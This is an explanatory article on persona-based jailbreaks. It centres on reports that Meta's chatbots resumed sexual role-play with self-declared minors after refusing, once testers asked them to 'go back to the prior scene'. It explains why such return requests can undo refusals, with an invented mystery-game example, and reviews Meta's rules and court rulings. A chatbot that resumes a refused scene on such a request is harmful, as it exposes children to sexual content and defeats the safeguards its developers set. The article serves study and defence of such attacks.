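# Persona-based jailbreaks: asking a role-playing chatbot to return to an earlier scene after it refuses

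## How does a chatbot play a character, and what is a refusal?

A jailbreak is any input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. In a persona-based jailbreak, the user does this through role-play: the chatbot takes on a character, or persona, and writes in that character's voice what it would otherwise decline to write. One such tactic needs no special skill. A user and a chatbot build up a fictional scene, and the chatbot refuses to take it further. The user then sends a return request, which asks the chatbot in ordinary words to go back to where they were. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that when Meta's chatbots refused or deflected sexual role-play with a user who claimed to be a minor, testers could regularly bring them back to it with a return request. The tactic matters most for companion chatbots, which companies offer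 for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks, because people ordinarily use them to carry on a continuing scene.

### What goes into a reply

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) represent the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. To turn the model into a chatbot, developers add a turn-taking system, which interleaves the user's messages with the model's output, and a dialogue prompt, which precedes the conversation, is hidden from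 the user and describes the character the chatbot is to play.

Every reply therefore starts from a document. It begins with hidden instructions from the operator, the company that runs the chatbot, followed by the transcript, which is the text of the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave, notes that users may not know the hidden instructions exist.

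By default the model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless: the application sends the full conversation history with each request. Programmers may even write earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so a transcript can contain replies that Claude never gave. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on long exchanges, put the same dependence into symbols. If q stands for what the user sends and r for what the model replies, the history at exchange t is

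hₜ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₜ),

and the model draws its next reply from π_θ(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ). Here θ stands for the model's trained parameters and zₜ for any extra material that the application supplies, such as a stored summary. A refusal in the second exchange is simply r₂. It enters the history as one more passage of text, and θ stays exactly as training left it.

Long conversations complicate this because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to select which parts of the history to send. OpenAI says that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not know which parts still reach the model. So in a role-play lasting many hours, a refusal can be left out of the model's input even if nobody deleted it.

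### A persona is text too

A persona can be set up in one sentence. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model it is a British nobleman and should answer elegantly. The review adds that characters set up this briefly are prone to break when the conversation runs over many turns or the scene changes.

Shanahan and colleagues explain why a chatbot's character can change during a conversation. The hidden prompt describes the character only briefly, and the conversation extends or overwrites that description, so a user can lead the chatbot, on purpose or by accident, into a role its designers never intended. The researchers compare the chatbot to an improvising actor and illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for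 the answer, it will name something that fits all its earlier replies. If the program generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because the model never selected one at the start. In the same way, they argue, the model never selects a single role, and at each point a range of characters remains consistent with the text so far.

Their paper deals mainly with models before the later training that makes them polite and safe. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to finished products. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training then refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users ordinarily meet. If that is right, a chatbot that breaks off a pirate story to refuse has switched from one character to another, and a return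 request asks it to switch back. The three researchers published this on Anthropic's own research blog and are unsure how complete their account is.

### Refusals and other safeguards

A refusal is a reply that declines a request or steers away from it, and the model produces it token by token like any other reply. Developers train the model on sample dialogues, reinforcing the answers they want and weakening the ones they do not. This makes refusals likely but does not guarantee them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why the company's released models still depart from the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach something contrary to them, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic's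 *Claude’s Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude, also acknowledges that the model's behaviour might not always match it.

The model computes each reply from the whole text of the conversation, including any earlier refusal. A refusal therefore doesn't stay in force by itself, and whether the model refuses a second time depends on how the text reads once the next message has been added.

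An earlier refusal does not count as a rule either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority: fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's own messages, those of the developer who builds the application, the user's, and then default guidelines. The chatbot's own earlier messages rank last and have no authority. This makes sense because otherwise one mistaken refusal would bind the chatbot for the rest of the conversation. But it also means that a model should refuse a second time because the original rule still applies, not because it refused before.

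Operators can add their own safeguards by writing them into the hidden instructions. These instructions are text in the same input as the conversation, and they work only to the extent that training has taught the model to prioritize them over the user's messages.

A filter works differently because it is separate from the model that writes the replies. It may be a guard model, a second model that reads messages or whole conversations and flags or blocks unsafe ones. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* describes filters that check Claude's output as it appears. When one of them detects a violation, the reply stops, sometimes after a word or two, and the application receives a refusal code but no message for the user, so it has to supply its own. A user who reads that the chatbot cannot continue may therefore be seeing either the model's own refusal or a notice from another program, and the two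 can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes another such system, which guarded a Claude model against people the company had invited to break it.

### An example: the mystery host

Suppose a company uses a language model to run a murder-mystery game. In hidden instructions, the company tells the model to play the host of a country-house weekend. The instructions include the fact that the cook poisoned the colonel and a rule that the host must never name the culprit.

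The player asks the host to start the evening in the library (turn 1). The host describes the fire, the nervous guests and a sealed letter from the dead colonel, which he is about to read aloud (turn 2). The player asks outright who did it (turn 3). The model drops the host's voice, says that naming the culprit would spoil the game and offers a clue (turn 4). The player then asks the host, without repeating the question, to go back to the library, to the moment before he read the letter (turn 5). The host breaks the seal and reads the letter, in which the colonel accuses the cook (turn 6).

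The model runs only to write turns 2, 4 and 6. The player sees the whole conversation but never the hidden instructions.

| Reply | What the model can see as it writes |
|---|---|
| Turn 2: the host sets the scene | Hidden instructions, including the culprit's name and the ban on giving it; turn 1 |
| Turn 4: the refusal | The same instructions; turns 1 to 3 |
| Turn 6: the name slips out | The same instructions; turns 1 to 5, with the refusal among them |

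The ban was in the input at both turn 4 and turn 6, and by turn 6 the input also included the refusal from turn 4. But the latest request had changed. At turn 3 the player asked for the one thing the instructions forbid, while at turn 5 the player asked for a scene to continue, and the next event in that scene was the reading of a letter.

This case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often a real model would slip. A better reply would have had the host find the crucial line burned away. The *Model Spec* recommends a very similar approach in an example where a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor who must not give a pupil the solution. The pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The reply that OpenAI marks as correct offers to work through the problem together and asks the pupil for the first step. By the same ranking, the player's request at turn 5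 can replace the player's own earlier requests but cannot cancel the developer's ban.

The *Model Spec* also states that when a model cannot tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. This gives less clear guidance in the mystery game. The earlier context includes the half-finished library scene, which is a reason for the host to read on, but also the player's plain wish to learn the name, which is a reason for the model to be cautious. The *Model Spec* does not discuss return requests specifically, so how its rules apply here has to be inferred.

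### Going back, asking again and rewinding

A player who is refused at turn 4 could also ask again, perhaps in different words. The refusal would stay in the transcript, as it does after a return request, but the newest message would again be the forbidden question.

In a rewind, the player changes the transcript itself by deleting or editing turn 3, or by having the program regenerate turn 4. The model then writes from a text that no longer contains the refusal. Each regeneration is also another draw from the same distribution. If a model refused a given request nine times in ten, ten independent attempts would produce at least one answer with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This calculation does not apply when the player asks again or requests a return to an earlier scene, because each new refusal then becomes part of the text the model reads next.

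"Context reset" is a misleading name for a return request, because the request erases nothing. Software documentation already uses the phrase to mean a rewind. Anthropic tells programmers to "reset" the context after one of its filters stops a reply, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the filter or by clearing the history, and warns that refusals will continue otherwise. A return request leaves both the triggering turn and the refusal in place, and in the reported cases the chatbot continued anyway. An experiment on rewinding therefore does not measure how well return requests work.

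### A short history of persona jailbreaks

People have used role-play to get around refusals for about as long as the public has had chatbots that refuse. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, users began sharing prompts for an alter ego named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who was supposedly free of the usual rules. Others presented a forbidden request as part of a story, a film script or a game. In February 2023, when Microsoft built a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, users coaxed the chatbot into threatening them or declaring its love. Shanahan and colleagues interpret this as role-play that had drifted away from its designers' intentions.

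*Do Anything Now* (2023) examined 1,405 jailbreak prompts in circulation and grouped them into 131 families by how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another. Only 11 families had nine or more members, so a few texts spread widely in many variants while most stayed rare.

Later persona jailbreaks dropped the open declaration that no rules apply. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) used detailed characters whose traits conflict with those of a helpful assistant. In their February 2026 conference version, they report success against models that companies deployed between 2023 and 2025. They argue that such personas are harder to detect than DAN because the prompt never tells the model to ignore its limits. A return request gives a filter even less to detect, since it introduces no new character and mentions no rules. If a filter checked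 only the message at turn 5 of the mystery game, it would have nothing to flag but a player's request to hear the rest of a story.

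## What happened when testers asked Meta's chatbots to go back to the prior scene?

Most of what the public knows about the return request comes from one newspaper investigation, Jeff Horwitz's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 26 April 2025. People familiar with Meta's work had told the newspaper that staff in several departments worried that the company had made its AI personas capable of sexual role-play without protecting underage users from it. The newspaper then tested the chatbots.

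### How the newspaper ran its tests

Over several months starting in January 2025, testers held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots. They talked to Meta AI, the company's assistant in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. It could speak in voices Meta had licensed from celebrities, including the actress Kristen Bell and the wrestler-turned-actor John Cena. Testers also talked to personas that other users had created with Meta's tools and that ran on the same technology.

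The testers presented themselves as people of different ages. Some used Instagram accounts listed as belonging to 13-year-olds, and others gave an age or school year in the conversation. Some presented themselves as adults, including a reporter who told a persona that described itself as a high-school pupil that he was a 43-year-old man.

A company can use a user's registered age to send them to a stricter version of its chatbot. If the user only mentions their age in conversation, the response depends on how the model weighs that statement. After the newspaper showed Meta its findings, the company made a version of Meta AI for registered teenagers that would not go beyond kissing. In the last days before publication, testers who only said they were underage could still often take part in romantic role-play with Meta AI.

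Testers mainly found that both Meta AI and many user-made personas would engage in sexual role-play with users who had said they were minors, and sometimes escalated it. The chatbots would also play a minor in sexual role-play with adults. When the tests began, sexual role-play happened even on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and stating an age and school year at the outset did not prevent it. In some tests the chatbot did not refuse, so the request to return to the prior scene is relevant only where it had first refused.

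### What the chatbots refused, and what happened next

Meta AI often resisted prompts that could lead to explicit material. It sometimes refused outright and sometimes tried to divert an underage user to a harmless activity, such as building a snowman. The Wall Street Journal reported that testers could regularly get past these barriers "simply by asking an AI persona to go back to the prior scene".

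The newspaper published nothing more about the tactic and gave no example of a return request. The words "go back to the prior scene" are the reporter's description of what testers asked for, but TechSpot, a technology news site, put them in quotation marks as the instruction given to the AI, which makes them look like a tester's actual message. Nobody outside the newspaper and Meta can tell whether the testers used one fixed sentence or many, or whether some of their messages also repeated part of the forbidden request. A message that did so would be partly a return request and partly a case of asking again.

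The newspaper also grouped outright refusals with diversions. When a persona suggests building a snowman, it is still in character and the story continues, so a user who asks to go back is choosing a different direction for the same story. After an outright refusal, the story has stopped and the transcript contains the chatbot's statement that it won't continue. Resuming the scene after that statement would be the more serious failure. The published account would read the same even if return requests worked well after diversions but only occasionally after outright refusals.

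The newspaper also did not say where the refusals came from. Some may have been the model's own replies, and others may have been notices from a separate filter. If a filter had stopped a reply, the next message would have had to get past both the model and the filter.

### Replies that acknowledged the problem

Some replies made clear that the situation was wrong. In one conversation, the tester asked a chatbot speaking in Cena's voice what would happen if a police officer walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The chatbot described the character being arrested for statutory rape, then losing his career, titles and sponsors. In another, Meta AI, playing a track coach in a relationship with a middle-school pupil, warned that the two had to be careful. Chatbots also routinely worked the tester's stated age into the story, including plans to keep the parents from finding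 out.

The replies show that the model had the relevant information, but they can't establish the newspaper's conclusion that the chatbots were aware the behaviour was immoral and illegal. The user's age was in the transcript, and the model could write out the legal consequences when asked, but it did so as part of the plot. A language model continues a text, and an arrest is a likely next event after a question about a policeman at the door. This makes the success of return requests less surprising. A refusal adds a statement to the transcript that the scene is unacceptable, and in these conversations the model had already produced such statements without leaving the role-play.

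A Meta employee described similar failures in an internal note. The employee wrote that in multiple examples from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system break its rules to find its weaknesses), the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts" even after the user had said they were 13. This is the best support for the newspaper's general finding because it comes from inside the company and from separate tests. But the employee gave no rate, and the published part of the note doesn't mention refusals or requests to return to a scene.

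### Meta's reply

Meta called the testing manipulative and said it did not represent how most people use AI companions. A spokesman said the use described was so manufactured "that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He added that the company had still taken further measures against people who want to spend hours manipulating its products into extreme uses.

The company backed this up with two figures. According to The Christian Post's *Meta's AI chatbots engaging minors in sexually explicit roleplays*, a spokesperson said Meta's models had refused prompts over 50 times more in the newspaper's tests than in the average conversation. Meta also estimated that sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, which credits the news site TechCrunch.

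This is a serious objection. Reporters who hold hundreds of conversations in search of failures will find some in almost any chatbot, and they will publish the worst. Their results are weak evidence of what happens to a teenager who wants help with an essay. If the models were refusing far more often than usual, the safeguards were evidently reacting to something out of the ordinary. The 0.02 per cent figure is equivalent to one response in 5,000.

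A user can ask to return to an earlier scene in one ordinary sentence, without intending to defeat a safeguard. A teenager annoyed that the story has turned to snowmen might well ask to go back to the earlier part. The Meta spokesman's description of people spending hours on manipulation fits elaborate jailbreaks much better than it fits such a request.

Meta could answer that asking to return to a scene is easy, but that the scene has to exist first and building one may take time. The newspaper did not publish how long the conversations had run before testers made that request, so this answer can't be ruled out. Other evidence points against it, though. The newspaper found that the chatbots moved rapidly from an imagined walk on a beach to expressions of desire, and the employee wrote of a few prompts. Some user-made personas tried to steer the conversation towards sex themselves. In February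 2025 the newspaper gave Meta transcripts of one such persona, which presented itself as a schoolgirl, and the persona was still available two months later. People familiar with the work also told the newspaper that people mainly used Meta's AI personas for companionship, often with romantic overtones. That makes it hard to defend calling romantic scenes in general "hypothetical", though it doesn't show that sexual role-play with minors was common.

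Meta's two figures also measure something other than the strength of a refusal. The 0.02 per cent is a share of all responses to under-18s, homework help included. In symbols, it estimates

P(sexual content),

while the newspaper's finding concerns

P(the scene continues | the chatbot has refused and the user asks to go back).

Sexual responses can be a tiny share of all responses to under-18s even if the tactic nearly always works. If 100 out of a million responses to under-18s followed a return request after a refusal, and 90 of those continued the sexual scene, the tactic would work 90 per cent of the time but account for only 0.009 per cent of all the responses, well within Meta's estimate.

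The comparison of refusals has a similar weakness. It suggests that the safeguards reacted often during the tests, but it does not show how often a refusal ended the role-play. Refusals and sexual role-play appeared in the same set of conversations, as one would expect if refusals were frequent and easily undone. Also, if Meta counted refusals per conversation and the testers' conversations were much longer than average, length alone would account for part of the difference.

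In the statements the newspaper printed, Meta disputed how representative the tests were but did not deny that its chatbots had written the replies.

### How much weight the finding can bear

The newspaper's tests show that asking a chatbot to return to an earlier scene can work. A few genuine transcripts are enough to show this without an experiment, but finding out how well the tactic works, or why, would take more evidence than the newspaper published.

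"Regularly" could mean ten successes in 12 attempts or ten in 40. The attack success rate, the share of test conversations in which the model produces the forbidden content, can't be calculated because two counts are missing: how many conversations included a return request after a refusal, and in how many of those the scene then continued. It also matters whether testers stopped after one failed return request or kept sending them, because a tactic that works on the fourth try is weaker than one that works on the first.

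There was no comparison with asking again either. A model that refuses a certain request only half the time may well comply on the second attempt whatever the user writes in between. The return request would then get the credit for what was simply an unreliable refusal. Three invented results show how much depends on this:

| Scene continues after a return request | Scene continues after the user asks again | What the result would suggest |
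|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 conversations | 20 of 100 | Returning to the scene itself helps to undo the refusal |
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | The refusal is weak against any second attempt |
| 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | The return request is the poorer tactic, though 20 successes might still look "regular" |

The newspaper's report is compatible with all three rows.

The newspaper also did not name the model versions behind Meta AI or the personas, and Meta changed its products during the investigation. A conversation from January and one from April may have involved different models, hidden instructions or filters. Nobody can now rerun the tests on the same systems, so failing to reproduce the result would not show that the original finding was wrong.

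Some of the scenes that testers resumed, at least those with adult users, may not count as jailbreaks because Meta may have chosen to allow them. According to people familiar with the decision, the company had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

There is no known published attempt to repeat the return-request test. The finding can look better confirmed than it is because so many others have reported it second-hand. A letter to Meta dated 27 May 2025 (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025), signed by officials from 28 states, restates the investigation at length. But its footnotes show that its account of the chatbots' behaviour relies on the newspaper, and it leaves out the return request. The signatories asked Meta whether it had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play and whether minors could still access it,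 but not how often the chatbots kept to their refusals.

Other groups also tested the broader problem. Two days after the newspaper's report, ParentsTogether Action's *Meta AI chatbots present grooming and sexual exploitation risks* (2025) described a conversation in which a researcher from the campaign group pretended to be 14. Meta AI urged her to accept a date with a 24-year-old she knew only from the internet. It then played the 24-year-old on that date, offering her wine and supporting her in lying to her parents. This independently confirms that Meta AI would continue such a scene with a user who claimed to be a child, but it is a single reported conversation and did not test what happens after a refusal.

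A broader retest came on 28 August 2025 from Common Sense Media (2025), an organisation that rates media and technology for families. Its testers used accounts with teenage ages on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. The full assessment, *Meta AI*, reports that the system had become much better at identifying and filtering sexual content for teenagers but still did not always block explicit role-play. In some conversations about drug use, role-play also escalated to sexual content.

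In that assessment, the system sometimes missed worrying situations when the messages lacked the explicit language that normally triggers a filter, as when a tester described a teacher grooming a pupil. A request to return to an earlier scene lacks such language too, so if Meta's filters still relied largely on explicit wording in August, they could at best have caught the chatbot's reply, not the request. Common Sense Media did not test this, and it published no success rates to compare with the newspaper's findings.

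### Meta's internal tests of June 2025

Meta's own red-teaming recorded failure rates of 66.8, 63.6 and 54.8 per cent for an unreleased product, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The figures come from an internal report of June 2025, which became public in February 2026 when New Mexico's case against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms came to trial.

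Meta said it never launched the product. If so, the figures come from a chatbot that no child used, and they aren't failure rates for Meta AI on Instagram. Testing a product, finding that it fails and keeping it off the market is also a proper use of red-teaming.

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist who testified as an expert witness, drew a less favourable conclusion from Meta's documents. He told the court they showed that the company had released chatbot features and its short-video product Reels without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). The two accounts could both be true, because Meta could have held back one chatbot after bad results and released others with too little testing. The dispute is over what the June figures show about the chatbots that people could actually use.

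The three rates provide little direct evidence about return requests because they do not separate them from other ways of provoking a failure. Red-teamers also choose their prompts to break the system, so a failure rate of 66.8 per cent does not mean that two in three ordinary conversations go wrong. Meta asked readers to apply the same caution to the newspaper's tests.

The internal tests weaken one part of Meta's earlier reply. In April 2025 the company dismissed the newspaper's conversations as manufactured, but its own safety staff used manufactured conversations to test whether a product was safe. If poor results in such tests were a reason to hold a product back, the newspaper's results can't be dismissed merely because its testers were trying to make the chatbot fail. Those results can still be criticised for lacking counts and comparisons.

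The jury in New Mexico found against Meta. *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), an article from NYU, where McCoy co-founded a research centre, reports that the jury concluded Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. That is a much broader question than whether a chatbot keeps refusing when a user asks it to return to an earlier scene.

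## Did Meta's own rules leave room for the tactic?

When a chatbot resumes a scene it has refused to continue, it may be breaking the company's rules, or the rules may allow most of the scene. Better training addresses the first problem, but the company has to change its rules to address the second. There is evidence of both problems at Meta, though none of it comes from tests of asking a chatbot to return to an earlier scene.

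### The exception for romantic role-play

Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation, in keeping with a business that serves all ages and depends on advertisers. According to The Wall Street Journal, this changed after the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, where contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's chatbot was far harder to manipulate than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. The company loosened its limits, and one of the changes exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

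This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode. The newspaper did not print the wording of the exception, so it is unclear whether the rule mentioned age. Staff warned that it would give underage users access to chatbots willing to engage in sexual role-play, and adults access to sexualised underage personas, but Meta went ahead. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

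Because of the exception, the same passage could be forbidden when a user asked for it with no lead-up and acceptable after a romance had led up to it. The model first had to classify the conversation, largely from the transcript, which the user helps to write.

### What the written standards allowed with children

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. If the people who judge sample replies follow such standards and mark a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, training won't discourage similar replies.

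The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* also quotes the next sentence, which made it "unacceptable to describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying". Another passage barred chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The approved examples came very close to these limits. Common Dreams cites one in which the chatbot's character leads a high-school pupil towards a bed.

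Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the revised document. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey's office objected that Meta had used the standards internally and revised them only after Reuters made them public.

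The passages seem unlikely to have been a simple mistake. According to the document that contained them, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist. They may not have agreed with every example in its 200 pages, and the document included a warning that the replies it permitted were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. But Meta didn't remove the passages until August, more than three months after the newspaper's report had given it good reason to check them.

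### How a return request could have used these rules

The table below combines the reported exception with the written standards. It simplifies both and leaves out the stricter limits for children under 13.

| What the chatbot writes | To an adult | To a user it knows to be a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content outside romantic role-play | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A romantic scene that stops short of sexual acts | Allowed | Allowed until August 2025 |
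| Sexual acts within a romantic role-play | Allowed under the exception | Forbidden |

Suppose the model refuses to take a romantic scene further with a user who has said they are 14. The refusal shifts the conversation from the romance to what the chatbot may write. The user then asks to go back to the prior scene, which restores the romantic setting, where the rule for adults allows the chatbot to continue. If the model gives too little weight to the user's age, it will continue as it would for an adult.

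This is an inference from the rules, and no published evidence shows that it happened in the newspaper's tests. The chatbots tended to work the tester's age into the story, so the model was still using it. If the inference is right, the age stopped counting as a reason to refuse but remained a detail of the plot.

The standards also left room for the tactic even if the model took the user's age into account. They allowed a chatbot to play a romantic scene with a child if it wasn't sexual, and the scene before the refusal may have been of that kind. A model that returned to it would be following its guidelines. The model would have to refuse again when the story reached the same limit, but the published passages only limit particular replies and don't tell the chatbot to end a romance after refusing part of it. A user could therefore keep returning to the permitted scene and approaching the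 limit again.

Neither route explains everything the newspaper found, such as the sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The standards forbade that, so if they were already in effect, the model was breaking them even without a return request. Return requests could also have worked because the model didn't follow the standards reliably, whatever the exception said.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would build the same scenes with the same model, wait for a refusal, and then vary what came next:

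- They could repeat the user's age in the return request. If the model had stopped giving weight to the age, the reminder should bring many of the refusals back.
- They could compare romantic scenes with scenes about something the company forbids to everyone, such as the murder-mystery host's secret. If return requests undid refusals equally often in both, the romantic exception would probably not be the cause.
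- They could record whether the model resumed a permitted scene and crossed the limit later, or produced forbidden content straight away. Only the former would fit the second route.

In each case they would also need to compare the return request with simply asking again. The cleanest comparison would be with a version of the model trained without the exception, which only Meta could supply. Meta also holds the hidden instructions from early 2025 and contractors' ratings of sample replies, which would show whether the company had rewarded chatbots for resuming a romance after a refusal.

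### What staff objected to, and what Zuckerberg is said to have wanted

Internal messages made public on 26 January 2026 show that Meta's safety staff had argued over these rules two years earlier. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained the messages for his lawsuit against the company. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved giving minors access to companion chatbots that safety staff warned could have sexual interactions.

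The longer Reuters text carried by Newsmax names some of the objectors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it advisable or defensible to create and market underage romantic personas for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these personas because they sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

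The evidence about Zuckerberg is mixed and second-hand, as the documents cited in the filing include no messages or memos he wrote. In a February 2024 message, an employee said Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens" and stop adults from using underage personas for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed", with an emphasis on choice and non-censorship, and wanted adults to be able to have racier conversations. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use.

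Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and argued that even those documents showed Zuckerberg giving the right direction on explicit chatbots and underage personas. The accusation is reasonable, because a plaintiff chooses documents that help its case. But Meta's defence relies on the same kind of evidence, an employee's account of what Zuckerberg believed.

If that account is accurate, Meta did not implement the instruction in its product. About a year later, Meta AI was engaging in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and in April 2025 Meta still allowed adults to have romantic role-play with personas that described themselves as high-school pupils. Meta's defence would then shift some of the blame from its chief executive's policy to how the company carried it out. The messages quoted by Reuters don't cover what a chatbot should do after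 refusing, so they don't directly support either route in the previous section.

### Why a company might want the scene to resume

Meta had lawful reasons to want its personas to stay in character. Its product staff had tried to get people to use them for holiday plans and homework, but people mainly used them for companionship. Contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI said in August 2025 that many users talked to it as they would to a friend or even a romantic partner (Fortune, 2025).

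For an adult in the middle of such a story, a refusal spoils the experience the product is meant to provide. It can also be a mistake, as when a model breaks off a harmless love scene because it has misread a phrase. Asking to go back is the obvious way for the user to correct this, and a chatbot that treated every refusal as final would make such mistakes permanent. A product team could therefore have good reason to train a persona to resume a scene when asked, but the same training would make return requests more effective when the refusal had been right.

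Current and former employees who had worked on designing and training Meta's AI products told Reuters that the content standards reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement. According to Common Dreams, two of them said Zuckerberg had complained to senior executives in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether Action called the policy a system designed to normalise inappropriate interactions with minors. The evidence supports the employees' account better than Knox's claim about intent, because a company can accept a risk to children in pursuit of engagement without intending the harm.

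Immersion and safety also conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 1,000 people ask to resume a romantic scene after a refusal, and 900 are adults the model refused by mistake while 100 have said they are minors. Always resuming would fail the minors, and never resuming would fail the adults. A chatbot that takes stated age into account can resume for the adults and refuse the minors, so Meta could stop when a user had said they were 13 without making the product worse for adults. The trade-off is harder for minors who never mention their age, because protecting them means either working out which users are minors or restricting everybody.

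### Stricter rules and a court order

Meta's later guidelines left much less room for the tactic. In September 2025 Business Insider reported on new instructions for the contractors who train the chatbots. TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025) reports that these prohibit romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. Chatbots may still discuss child exploitation in an academic or preventive context, according to Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*. Stone told Business Insider that the rules reflected Meta's policy and that the company had other guardrails.

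Under the ban on romance, a chatbot may no longer play romantic scenes with minors, even if they aren't sexual. A model that follows the ban should refuse to resume the earlier scene at all. This rule is also easier to apply, because the model no longer has to detect when a romantic scene has become sexual. It still has to keep track of the fact that the user is a minor and give that priority over the story. Only tests of the finished chatbots can show how well the models learned what the guidelines tell contractors to teach.

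The first stage of the New Mexico case ended with a jury verdict in March 2026. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. On 6 August he ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million.

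Most of the findings on harm concern social media, but Biedscheid also found that the harm extended to sexualised use of Meta's chatbots. He relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified that both adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots this way. The judgment counts possible misuse as part of the problem Meta has to address, whereas Meta had cited manipulation to play down the newspaper's tests.

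Meta must prevent children in New Mexico from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, a Reuters report published by KSL. It must also stop adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child. Attorney General Torrez considered the limits on chatbots among the most important parts of the ruling, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

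As reported, the order requires Meta to prevent a result, whatever the user types to bring it about. A chatbot that refused a child and then resumed the romance on request would fail to meet the order, just as one that never refused would. But the order lasts only five years, and according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the safeguards for children apply only in New Mexico and Meta has no deadline for introducing them. Meta has said it will appeal.

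## Does refusing once make a chatbot more likely to refuse again?

After a chatbot refuses, its model reads that refusal before each later reply, which should make another refusal more likely. Conversations that open with a refusal rarely end with the chatbot breaking its rules. But The Wall Street Journal's testers could regularly undo refusals by asking the chatbot to return to an earlier scene.

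The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A model may refuse twice because both requests were bad. In experiments that held the request constant, the effect of an earlier refusal depended on the model and on what the user asked for next. None of these experiments tested a request to return to an earlier scene.

### Conversations that open with a refusal

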